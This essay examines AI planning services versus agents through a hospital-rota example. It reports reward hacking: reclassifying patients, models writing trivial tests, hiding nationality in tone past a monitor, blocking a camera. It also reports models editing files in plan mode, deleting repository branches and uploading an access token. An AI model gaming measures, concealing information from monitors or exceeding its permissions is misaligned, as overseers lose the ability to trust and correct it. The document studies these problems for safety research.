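In the same year, Bratman, Israel and Pollack's *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* criticised planning programs built on the assumption that the world doesn't change between planning and execution. Some programs could replan when something went wrong, but they relied on the same assumption while replanning. Constant rethinking wouldn't solve this, because thinking takes time and the world changes in the meantime.

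Bratman and his co-authors concluded that plans should be stable and partial. An agent that reopens its plan after every surprise loses most of the benefit of having one, and detailed instructions for the distant future are often a waste of effort. Their proposed agent discards options that conflict with its current plan, unless an option meets a condition that the designers consider important enough to justify reconsidering the plan. The agent never settles on anything if these conditions are too sensitive, and misses changes that matter if they aren't sensitive enough.

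The hospital could add such a condition to its script by having it stop and call a manager whenever any ward is more than 95 per cent full. This would have caught the problem at step 7, but not one that nobody had anticipated, such as an inexperienced replacement on a ward that still had beds free.

Partial plans also leave decisions to the executor. For example, "Move two nurses to the evening shift" doesn't specify which nurses. People carrying out the plan make such choices themselves, often without thinking of them as choices, but if software carries it out, the software makes them, even if people approved every line of the plan.

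### Contingent plans as policies

A planner can prepare for surprises by writing a contingent plan, which gives different instructions for different observations. Suppose the hospital's plan has ten weekly steps, and after each step the average wait has either fallen or not fallen. There is one decision to make in the first week, two possible situations in the second, four in the third, and so on:

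1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

A plan that covers all 1,023 decision points is a policy, meaning a rule that says what to do in every situation that may be observed. A short program can express one such policy:

- In week 1, add a nurse to the evening shift.
- In each of the next nine weeks, add another nurse if the average wait did not fall in the previous week. Otherwise leave the rota alone.

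This only works because the instructions follow a pattern. A plan with 1,023 unrelated instructions would need a much longer program.

The hospital's software runs this program with closed-loop execution, even though the planner may have finished its work months earlier. If the planner would have given the same answers, an outside observer could not tell whether the software was following the program or querying the planner each week. So a plan can steer the hospital towards a target even if the planning service that produced it never acts.

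The contingent plan has no instruction for a cyberattack that wipes out the waiting-time records, but a planner that the software consults again could work out a response. People can also inspect a contingent plan before anyone uses it. Reading 1,023 instructions at one a minute would take about 17 hours. Reading the short program takes a few seconds, but the reader still has to work out what it will do. For example, if waits keep rising because nurses are ill, the program will request ten extra nurses who aren't available.

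A plan can also contain the instruction "ask the planning service what to do next, and do it". Soares suggested something similar for problems too complicated to plan in advance. If a hospital's software follows this instruction, the software becomes the automatic executor of the service's plans.

### Plans that create agents

The service could achieve the same result by including another system in its plan. Step 4 might be to give a scheduling agent access to the hospital's rota and instruct it to keep the average wait below 120 minutes. The service would still have produced only text, but a hospital that followed the plan would have an agent with a standing goal.

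Drexler accepts that a sufficiently broad set of AI services could build superintelligent agents unless somebody imposed limits. But he argues that people would already have equally capable services for advice and security, and could give the security services far more resources than any rogue agent would have. This answer is reasonable for a government that can monitor such threats, but less helpful to a hospital whose managers don't realise that step 4 is different in kind from hiring a scheduler. The managers could require the service to mark every step that starts a program with a continuing goal, and to list who can switch that program off.

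A planning service may also carry out its own plan for how to search. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom imagines software that first plans which possibilities to explore, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. The software might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt the search. A requester can reject the plan in the final answer, but the software acts on its search plan without anyone reviewing it first.

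Bostrom's scenario requires a search process that can affect things outside itself. A* can't do this, because its search consists only of choosing which state to examine next. A language model that can browse the web and run code while it thinks has many more options. Developers can limit it to fixed data and hardware, but its plans will be somewhat worse.

### Whether competition turns tools into agents

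Even if planning services can remain separate from agents, their users may not want them to. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people towards agents because agents are faster and more intelligent.

His argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process left unimproved limit how much faster the whole can get. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. The better the software gets, the more the firm gains by removing the supervisor, even if the replacement is worse in other respects.

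People who check an AI's plans can also stop being useful. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which human players use chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing, and people chose among their suggestions. Gwern says that around 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

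Gwern's argument about intelligence starts from the fact that an agent can always choose to only give advice. With enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should therefore do at least as well as a tool. An agent can also choose which data to collect. For example, a medical trial that adjusts to early results can often finish with far fewer patients than one with a fixed design. He also cites YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learned from the longer-term effects of its recommendations. A lead researcher called the result the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

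This argument applies more strongly to training a planner than to using one. AlphaGo, the Go program that Gwern cites, surpassed human players after practising against itself, but its practice moves affected only games. A developer could likewise train a planner by letting it act in simulations, then sell it as a service that only returns plans. If the planner needs new evidence from the hospital, the staff can run a trial and send back the results. Much of the remaining disadvantage is delay, so the argument again depends largely on speed.

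How much a review slows a project depends on how long the rest of the work takes. If managers take two weeks to review a plan that takes 50 weeks to carry out, skipping the review would shorten the project from 52 weeks to 50, making it about 4 per cent faster. If software can revise tonight's rota in five minutes but a manager needs another hour to approve it, skipping approval would make the process 13 times as fast. Amdahl's law therefore supports both Drexler's view that people have time to make strategic decisions and Gwern's view that they will give up routine ones.

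Drexler also distinguishes taking part in a process from guiding and monitoring it. He argues that in AI research, people can set objectives, assess results and watch for danger without approving each step, so their involvement need not delay the work. He limits this argument to basic research and expects products that affect the world directly to need much more human involvement.

Gwern concedes that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them. He predicts the direction of change more than its speed. A hospital that faces lawsuits and inspections might keep slow human review for decades after trading firms have abandoned it.

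### Levels of autonomy

Developers don't have to choose between a system that only plans and one that runs unattended. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five levels, named after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | How the hospital might use the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The managers plan the work and ask for help with parts of it |
| 2 | Collaborator | The system drafts a plan, the managers edit it, and both carry out steps |
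| 3 | Consultant | The system plans and does the work, and the managers comment and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The managers mainly grant or refuse permission |
| 5 | Observer | The managers watch |

The framework treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability. Developers can make a very capable system consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended if its task is simple. The framework also separates autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision.

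At levels 2 and 3, the user reviews a plan and the same system then carries out some or all of it. Coding tools such as Claude Code can also work this way. The plan is then a stage in an agent's work instead of an alternative to having an agent. Reviewing it still gives people a good opportunity to object before anything happens, if the system waits for their answer. But the protection depends on how closely the later actions follow the plan, and a plan as vague as "fix the login page" leaves nearly every decision to the system.

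Carrying out a plan automatically can be compatible with Drexler's position. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he wants people to steer AI through structured workflows, and a workflow can include automatic steps. His claim would fail if people stopped making the important choices between those steps.

### What people decide and what they approve

The most detailed evidence comes from coding, much of it from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model identified the meaningful decisions in the transcripts and classified each one as made by the user or by Claude.

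On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about ten actions per instruction, and sometimes more than 100. When Claude made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per instruction.

This is roughly the division of labour that Drexler predicted, though the decisions were much smaller than the ones he had in mind. The averages also weight every decision equally, so choosing a file name counts as much as deleting a database. The study left out sessions that ran without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. People presumably made a much smaller share of the decisions in those sessions.

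Experts delegated more with each instruction than novices did, setting off about 12 actions compared with five. Expertise here meant knowing the subject, not necessarily programming, so an accountant asking for accounting software could count as an expert. Heavy delegation therefore doesn't always mean that users lack expertise.

Approving individual actions seems to work much less well. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away, which is Gwern's bottleneck on a small scale. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving actions but stop paying close attention.

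Anthropic reports that by August 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of requests for single actions but rejecting 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented. People are clearly willing to challenge a plan, which is encouraging for planning services, but the gap doesn't prove that they review plans well. Most single actions are probably harmless, and a user may reject a sensible plan because of its style.

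Many users had stopped answering the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports from earlier Anthropic research that new users let Claude approve everything automatically about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by their 750th session. Users change how much autonomy a system has when its design gets in their way, even if autonomy is a design decision, as the five-level framework holds.

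Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous actions by having a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. A hospital manager might pay closer attention, but probably wouldn't keep it up through hundreds of rota changes.

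A classifier, a program that judges whether an action is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. People caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have blocked 943, or just under 90 per cent. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making this classifier the default in place of human approval for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

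Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier, it found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for. Another language model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own settings, so differences between the users or their tasks might explain part of the gap. Such differences might also explain part of Anthropic's finding that business users of the classifier completed about 25 per cent more code changes.

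Closed-loop execution makes the classifier's job harder, because a model that meets a block can try something else. Anthropic says Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. If a model instead kept trying dangerous alternatives, and each had an independent 11 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed is

1 − 0.89³ ≈ 0.30

Claude Code returns to manual approval after three actions in a row are blocked, or 20 in a session. This limits how long the system can keep looking for a way around an obstacle, but the decision then goes back to people who may approve almost anything.

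These figures support Gwern's prediction for small, frequent decisions, although convenience seems to have driven the change at least as much as competition. They also support Drexler's claim that people can keep control of larger decisions, at least while someone is present and has a plan to review. Anthropic still recommends that people check Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to important live systems. A hospital could similarly let software swap shifts within agreed limits but require a manager to approve any step that closes a ward.

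## Grading plans by their results or by judging them in advance

A planner that never acts can still learn from what happens when people act on its plans. Developers usually train a planner by scoring its plans and adjusting the model so that high-scoring plans become more likely. In outcome grading, someone carries out the plan and the score depends on what happened. In advance evaluation, a person or another AI system scores the plan before anyone carries it out. Planners trained by these two methods can return very different plans.

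### One hospital plan under both scores

Suppose a developer trains the hospital's planner by scoring each plan on how many minutes it cuts from the average wait, which is currently 240 minutes. The hospital's software times each patient from check-in until they leave the waiting room. One plan opens a separate stream for minor injuries and cuts the actual wait to 150 minutes. Another moves patients to a side room after about two hours and reclassifies them as "under assessment". The recorded wait falls to 120 minutes, but patients still wait 240 minutes to see a doctor. The planner can describe the reclassification plainly or call the side room a "rapid assessment zone".

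| Plan | Real wait | Recorded wait | Score from the records | Score from a hurried judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stream for minor injuries | 150 | 150 | 90 | 80 |
| Reclassification, described plainly | 240 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Reclassification, called a "rapid assessment zone" | 240 | 120 | 120 | 100 |

Outcome grading favours reclassification under either description. Suppose the planner proposes it only once in every 100 answers at first and otherwise proposes the separate stream, and each round of training multiplies the odds of reclassification by 1.5. After 20 rounds the odds are

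(1/99) × 1.5²⁰ ≈ 34 to 1

The planner now proposes reclassification 97 per cent of the time. This can happen without any intention to deceive. If a plan happened to move the check-in desk behind a second queue, the clock would start later and the score would rise, even if the planner didn't model the reason and the managers didn't know it.

Outcome grading also rewards a plan's effects on its readers and on later steps. If the managers carry out only the plans that appeal to them, and unused plans score zero, training rewards appealing reports. If a step in January leads the hospital to adopt a looser definition of "arrival", a score based on December's records rewards that step. Conditional optimization would remove the credit for getting a plan accepted, but not for reclassifying patients afterwards.

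With advance evaluation, the score depends on what the judge expects. The hurried judge in the table notices the problem when the plan describes it plainly but misses it when the plan uses the euphemism, so training teaches the planner to use the euphemism. A judge who always asked when a doctor would see each patient would give both versions a zero, and the separate stream would score highest. Careful reading therefore improves training under advance evaluation, but it doesn't change the score under outcome grading, which comes from the records. The judge would also see no reason to move the check-in desk, so training would not reinforce that accident.

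### Approval and process supervision

Christiano proposed a version of advance evaluation in 2014. In *Approval directed agents*, he noted that most work on AI safety assumed machines that pursue goals. His alternative, which he defined in *Abstract approval-direction*, picks the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = how good the human operator would consider a to be, upon reflection

A goal-directed design would grade an action's results with a utility function U. Christiano thought approval was easier to define, because grading outcomes directly could in principle require an overseer able to assess the entire future. He granted that some serious problems affect both designs equally.

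The later essay *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* uses honesty to illustrate the appeal of such a system, which would not lie to its supervisors, because they would not want it to. It adds that this sounds much simpler than it is. One difficulty is that V refers to what people would think on reflection, while real training uses the ratings they give in the time available. The "rapid assessment zone" scores well with a hurried judge but badly on reflection.

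*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the organisation that built the research assistant Elicit, made a related case. Stuhlmüller and Byun credited most of the ideas to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. They placed machine learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based, where training adjusts the parts of a system in whatever way improves the final result, to process-based, where people specify and check the steps. For the hospital, supervising the process might mean checking how the planner forecast arrivals and why it rejected other options.

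One reader objected that people might use their limited time better by specifying the outcome more precisely. That would work in the hospital's case, since reclassifying patients wouldn't help if they were timed until they saw a doctor. But people have to know about a loophole before they can close it, and a planner with thousands of training rounds may find one that nobody has noticed.

Scoring individual steps also doesn't keep results out of training. If a developer adds the step scores to a final score from the records, training favours steps that look good to the judge and raise the final score, including steps that raise it for reasons the judge missed.

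### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval to prevent some kinds of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely.

Suppose the hospital's planner writes a new plan each month for a year. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each month's plan to maximize

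reward this month + expected rewards in all later months

MONA replaces the later rewards with a judge's opinion:

reward this month + the judge's approval of this month's plan

Training is myopic, or short-sighted, because a plan gets no credit for later rewards. The approval is non-myopic because the judge considers whether the plan will help in the long run. A plan to change the definition of "arrival" in January therefore gets credit only if the judge thinks the change is a good idea, even if December's figures improve. The judge can use forecasts, committees or other AI systems, but shouldn't base the approval on the plan's actual results.

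Farquhar and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to compare the incentives each method creates. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while MONA limits that incentive to the current state, the current reward and the judge's approval. A planner trained with MONA could therefore still gain by misleading the judge about this month's plan.

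A planner trained myopically could also gain from any trick that fits within one step. If its reward for January depends on the waiting time recorded that month, it can still raise its reward by reclassifying patients in January. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough for people to evaluate accurately. A service that writes a single plan per request and learns only from ratings of that plan is already trained myopically, but its single step might be a year-long plan that nobody can evaluate.

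### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, and had two steps each.

In the programming test, the model wrote tests for a piece of software and then the software itself. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, even if they covered very little, and then for software that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivially easy tests and poor software that passed them. It earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on hidden, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same reward information, and the pattern held in ten training runs of each. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer so that it would start with room to improve.

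In the loan test, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the monitor almost never flagged it. The summary for a Welsh woman who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 contained praise for her low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary contained a warning that she had very little to spare. The model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. The MONA model scored about as high as possible without that information, and changing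 the nationality did not affect its performance. The researchers ran each method five times.

The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. The researchers suspect it already had a habit of not mentioning nationality, so developers can't assume that a model hides something only because training punished it for being open.

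The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which a program should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but the program can score twice by pushing another box in front of the camera. Programs that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera, while the MONA program did not. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the program needed to optimize over more steps to do the task well. Even with large errors, the researchers could find how many steps to optimize over so that the program performed well without blocking the camera.

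These results support the claim that short-sighted training can prevent a system from learning to set up tricks for later. However, the environments are much simpler than a hospital, and the researchers designed them so that the tricks needed more than one step. In a fourth environment, they tested whether MONA would reduce collusion between two models bidding in auctions. The test was inconclusive because neither method produced stable collusion.

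### When results leak back into approval

The loan experiment also shows why the judge shouldn't learn the result first. The researchers replaced the judge's opinion with the result of a loan decision made by a frozen model, one that training no longer changed. The model in training quickly learned to convey nationality through its tone again, because the frozen model responded to that tone.

A prediction market could fail similarly. If the hospital asked traders whether a plan would lower the recorded wait, traders who noticed the reclassification would bet on success. The planner would then get high approval for a trick the managers hadn't understood. Farquhar and colleagues think it is safest for the judge to ask whether a step would help them finish the job themselves, but this rules out any plan the judge couldn't complete. They expect it will often be better for the judge to predict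 how useful the step will be if the AI continues the work, without seeing what the AI does next.

MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training, since it doesn't aim for the total. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with a move by AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. A judge would probably not have approved of it in advance. On the other hand, they prove that if the approval equals the results an expert could expect to achieve after each action, a perfectly trained MONA system does at least as well as the expert:

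V(MONA) ≥ V(expert)

V here is the expected total reward. People can often recognise a good step they wouldn't have thought of, so the system can improve on the expert. The theorem assumes we know exactly what the expert would achieve, which nobody knows for a hospital.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because better monitoring could probably catch most reward hacking. They also stress that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee good behaviour. Ngo had warned in 2020 that a system trained one step at a time might still learn to optimize for longer-term results.

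Heath (2026), an independent researcher, tested MONA with a more realistic judge in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original researchers' released data from a neural-network version of the task, ordinary training led to hacking 91.5 per cent of the time, while MONA with perfect approval led to no hacking and to the intended behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained to estimate whether an action belonged to intended or hacking behaviour. His best run had no hacking but achieved the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time.

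That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath attributes the low success rate to insufficient training. The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because a program that can barely do the task may not have learned to cheat at it either.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Even a judge with no systematic bias will tend to overrate the plan that comes out on top. Suppose the true quality of plans follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's errors follow the same distribution, independently of quality:

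score = true quality + error

The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the best score averages

2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5

Quality and error contribute equally to that score on average, so the plan is truly worth only about 1.8. The same calculation works for other numbers of plans:

| Plans judged | Average score of the winner | Its average true quality |
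|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Choosing the highest-scoring plan still helps, since a plan picked at random is worth 0 on average. But the more plans the judge compares, the more the top score overstates that plan's quality. More accurate judging narrows this gap. If the hospital averages the scores of four judges whose errors are independent, the best of 100 plans scores about 2.8 but is worth about 2.2.

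Rare but large errors can make a wider search harmful. Suppose one plan in 1,000 contains something like the "rapid assessment zone" that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its quality. A search of 100 plans has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a plan, and the highest-scoring plan has an average quality of about 1.6. In a search of 10,000 plans, one of these overrated plans almost always scores highest, and the average quality falls to about 1.1.

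Training a planner against a judge can be worse than using the judge once to choose among plans, because the planner learns which features the judge overrates and produces more of them. Heath cites earlier research by Gao and colleagues, who found that as training against a model standing in for human judges continued, performance by a more reliable standard first improved and then declined.

Outcome grading can also overrate the plan that scores best. A plan may score well because the hospital had a mild winter. This kind of luck tends to average out if the developer tries each plan in many hospitals over several years. The effect of the reclassification would not average out, because it lowers the recorded wait everywhere.

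### What happened when researchers carried out the plans

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides unusually direct evidence about judging plans in advance. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas written by people or by a system based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each of 43 recruited researchers an idea in their preferred topics. Nineteen carried out human ideas and 24 carried out AI ideas, without knowing which kind they had. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

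Average scores out of 10 changed as follows:

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas started ahead and finished behind, but the final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The study is strong evidence that the judges overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

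The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, many had assumed that the method would work. Afterwards, nearly all considered whether it had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI proposals had promised things that were impractical or impossible. One relied on data that didn't exist. Another won praise for involving native speakers of several languages, but the researcher replaced them with an automatic test to save time and money.

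Changes like these explain only a small part of the drop. The researchers dropped a planned evaluation by people from six AI ideas, and the results barely changed when Si and colleagues excluded those six. The reviewers also thought the researchers had followed both kinds of idea about equally faithfully.

Selection may have contributed. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the AI system generated 4,000 initial ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. If the ranking favoured the same features that later impressed the human judges, it would have picked ideas that looked better than they were. The study can't separate this effect from other weaknesses of the model's ideas.

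The ratings were also poor predictors of which ideas would do well. For effectiveness, the correlation between scores before and after the experiments was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ones. If the correlation between scores and true quality is ρ, the best-scored of 100 plans is worth 2.51 × ρ on average. This gives 1.8 for the bell-curve example, where the correlation is 0.71, but only about 0.4 for a correlation of 0.17.

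With 24 AI ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.25 to 0.54. The final reviews were also imperfect measures of quality, which would make the judges look worse than they were. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and the AI system is now several generations old. Newer models may write better proposals, but those proposals wouldn't necessarily be easier to judge.

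### Training planners on checklists

Despite these problems, developers who train models to write research plans increasingly judge the plans in advance, because carrying out every plan would take too long. A common method is to score each plan against a rubric, which lists what a good plan for that goal should include.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) used language models to extract research goals and grading rubrics from expert-written documents. It then trained a planner on those goals, with a copy of the model from before training grading the plans against the rubrics. This avoids the need for a stronger model as judge, but the grader may share the planner's blind spots. The researchers also checked the method with an extensive human study. Such a study can detect plans that the grader rates highly and people don't, but it can't detect plans that both rate highly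 and that fail when carried out.

A request can also reveal what the rubric rewards. If the hospital's request mentions minor injuries and the rubric gives a point for dealing with them, a planner can earn the point by repeating the request. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, tried to prevent this by writing each question from the goal and background of a scientific paper and the rubric from its methods and experiments. They report that the question revealed 3.7 per cent of the criteria, compared with 11.9 to 34.1 per cent in existing collections. Models trained on their data won 58.1 per cent of three-way comparisons, against 28.2 per cent for models trained on a rival collection.

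That is a large improvement in how the plans compare when judged in advance. It doesn't show how much better they would work in practice, and the results from Si and colleagues are a reason not to assume they would work better at all.

AI judges may also bias planners. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) notes that such judges vary considerably between tasks, so developers need to check them against human ratings. It cites research in which language models reviewing papers gave too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty, compared with experts. A planner trained on such reviews might produce plans that are technically sound but unoriginal.

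### Which plans people can judge in advance

Judging a plan in advance works best when the judge can check it without guessing how the world will respond. VAL can check a delivery plan this way. Hospital managers can probably judge a change to next week's rota, because they have seen many similar changes and know what usually goes wrong. They will do worse at judging a new way of organising the whole department, because its success depends on how hundreds of people react. Research ideas are similarly hard to judge, because people do research to find out things they don't already know.

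A developer who never uses results gives up brilliant surprises like AlphaGo's move, and the planner also learns the judge's mistakes. If the managers wrongly believe that opening more beds always shortens waits, they will keep rewarding plans to open beds when they judge plans in advance. Grading plans by their results would eventually correct this.

Si and colleagues propose making more use of results, either by training models on past results to predict which ideas will work or by rewarding an idea generator directly for successful experiments. This is almost the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues recommend for very capable systems. The better choice depends largely on whether a plan can influence the measurement that grades it. A developer can learn fairly safely from an experiment that scores software on hidden tests. Learning from the hospital's waiting-time records is riskier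 because the staff who carry out the plan also produce the records.

The developer could use results to improve the judge instead of scoring the planner's own plans. But a judge trained on other hospitals' records could learn that reclassification works. The results would have to come from a measure that the plans can't easily distort, such as inspectors timing a random sample of patients until they see a doctor. If individual waits have a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the average for a sample of 200 patients would be within about 8 minutes of the true average 95 per cent of the time. That is precise enough to tell an average wait of 240 minutes from one of 120, as long as the staff don't know which patients the inspectors are timing.

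## Whether models trained to act behave differently when asked only for plans

Even if a developer judges every plan before it is carried out, results may still have shaped the planner, because the same model may also have been trained to carry out tasks. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic have all used reinforcement learning on programming problems and other tasks to train their leading models, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI. When asked only for a plan, one of these models might write the same plan as a model that had never acted, or the plan might reflect habits it learned while acting.

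### Plan modes in coding tools

Several coding tools offer a plan-only mode. The model in these tools can act, but developers instruct it only to propose a plan, and sometimes they also restrict the actions it can take.

The programmer Armin Ronacher examined Claude Code's plan mode for his post *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025). He found that it used the usual system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) with some extra text, including repeated reminders not to change anything. He had assumed that the software made the model's tools read-only, but the tools for editing files were still there, and the model seemed to use one of them to write the plan. Ronacher could find no enforcement beyond the added text.

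Anthropic's documentation now describes a firmer limit. Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. This exception may cover many sessions, since a quarter of interactive ones started with those checks switched off. Claude can still run shell commands while it plans. By default, a classifier reviews most of them. Without the classifier, the user has to approve any command that isn't on a built-in read-only list.

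*Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) explains that Google limits the model's tools in plan mode, so it can read and search code but can write only to its own plan files. Gemini CLI can also send planning to a stronger model, so the model that writes a plan may not be the one that carries it out. *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists one command for switching OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to plan mode and a separate command for changing its permissions, including a read-only setting.

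In all three tools, the model still works as an agent while it plans. It picks a file, reads it and picks the next one, to produce a good plan.

### Restrictions and tendencies

Taking away a model's editing tool stops it from editing files, but doesn't necessarily change whether it would edit them if it had the tool. For example, a model that tries to edit files in 5 per cent of planning sessions may keep trying just as often after its developers block edits, even though the attempts will fail.

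*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured what models attempted separately from what resulted. It gave six leading models simulated tools in six fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law, and asked for things the models should refuse, such as confidential patient records. In some runs, enforcement software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. The software reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls just as often as they did without it.

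However, the second result was almost inevitable, because a model found out about the software only when it blocked a call, and by then the run already counted as containing an attempt. The experiment illustrates the difference between a restriction and a tendency well, but it is poor evidence about whether a model that knows of a restriction would stop trying to get around it.

Instructions did change what the models attempted. Cartagena and Teixeira compared a neutral system prompt with one that stressed authorisation and one that encouraged tool use. The share of runs with no forbidden attempt varied across the three prompts by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. So an instruction to plan can probably change a model's tendencies a good deal, though less reliably than a block changes the outcome.

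Neither kind of control does much to limit what a plan can contain. Software that blocks every edit will still let through a plan that includes giving the planner permanent access to the payroll system.

### Models that acted when told to plan

Users of another coding tool, Cursor, have reported several cases of models making changes in plan mode. *Another PLAN-mode disaster* describes one with Claude Opus 4.5. The user had let the model make a test change to a program, which then crashed. The user switched back to plan mode and shared the crash output. The model's context contained a reminder not to edit anything, but the model changed a file and rebuilt the program.

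The report includes an explanation, apparently written by the model, that attributes the mistake to "debugging momentum". A model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence about the cause, but Cursor's staff also suspected that earlier actions in the conversation had confused the model. In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, a staff member acknowledged that the mode "doesn't reliably follow its read-only limits", especially in long conversations, and that the problem affected different models. Staff recommended starting a new chat and explicitly asking for an update to the plan. The user tried both, and the model still changed the code.

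The choice of model seems to matter too. After a user complained about Gemini 3 Pro in *Plan mode allows editing files still*, staff suggested switching to Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-5. But a later report, *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, involved Claude 4.6 Opus, so changing models didn't fully solve the problem.

These complaints show that an instruction to plan can fail, but not how often, because nobody has reported how many planning sessions went well. They also contain no sign of a hidden aim. The model in the crash was working on the bug its user wanted fixed. It probably made another edit because that continued a long record of edits.

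Models also exceed their authority when they do have permission to act. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, a model misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, a model uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, a model tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative its user hadn't intended, and documented the pattern in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests.

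An overeager planner would be a nuisance to the hospital even without any tools. If the managers asked for a new evening rota, it might also plan a reorganisation of the outpatient clinic. The incidents don't show that this happens, because they involve actions, not plans.

### How training to act could change plans

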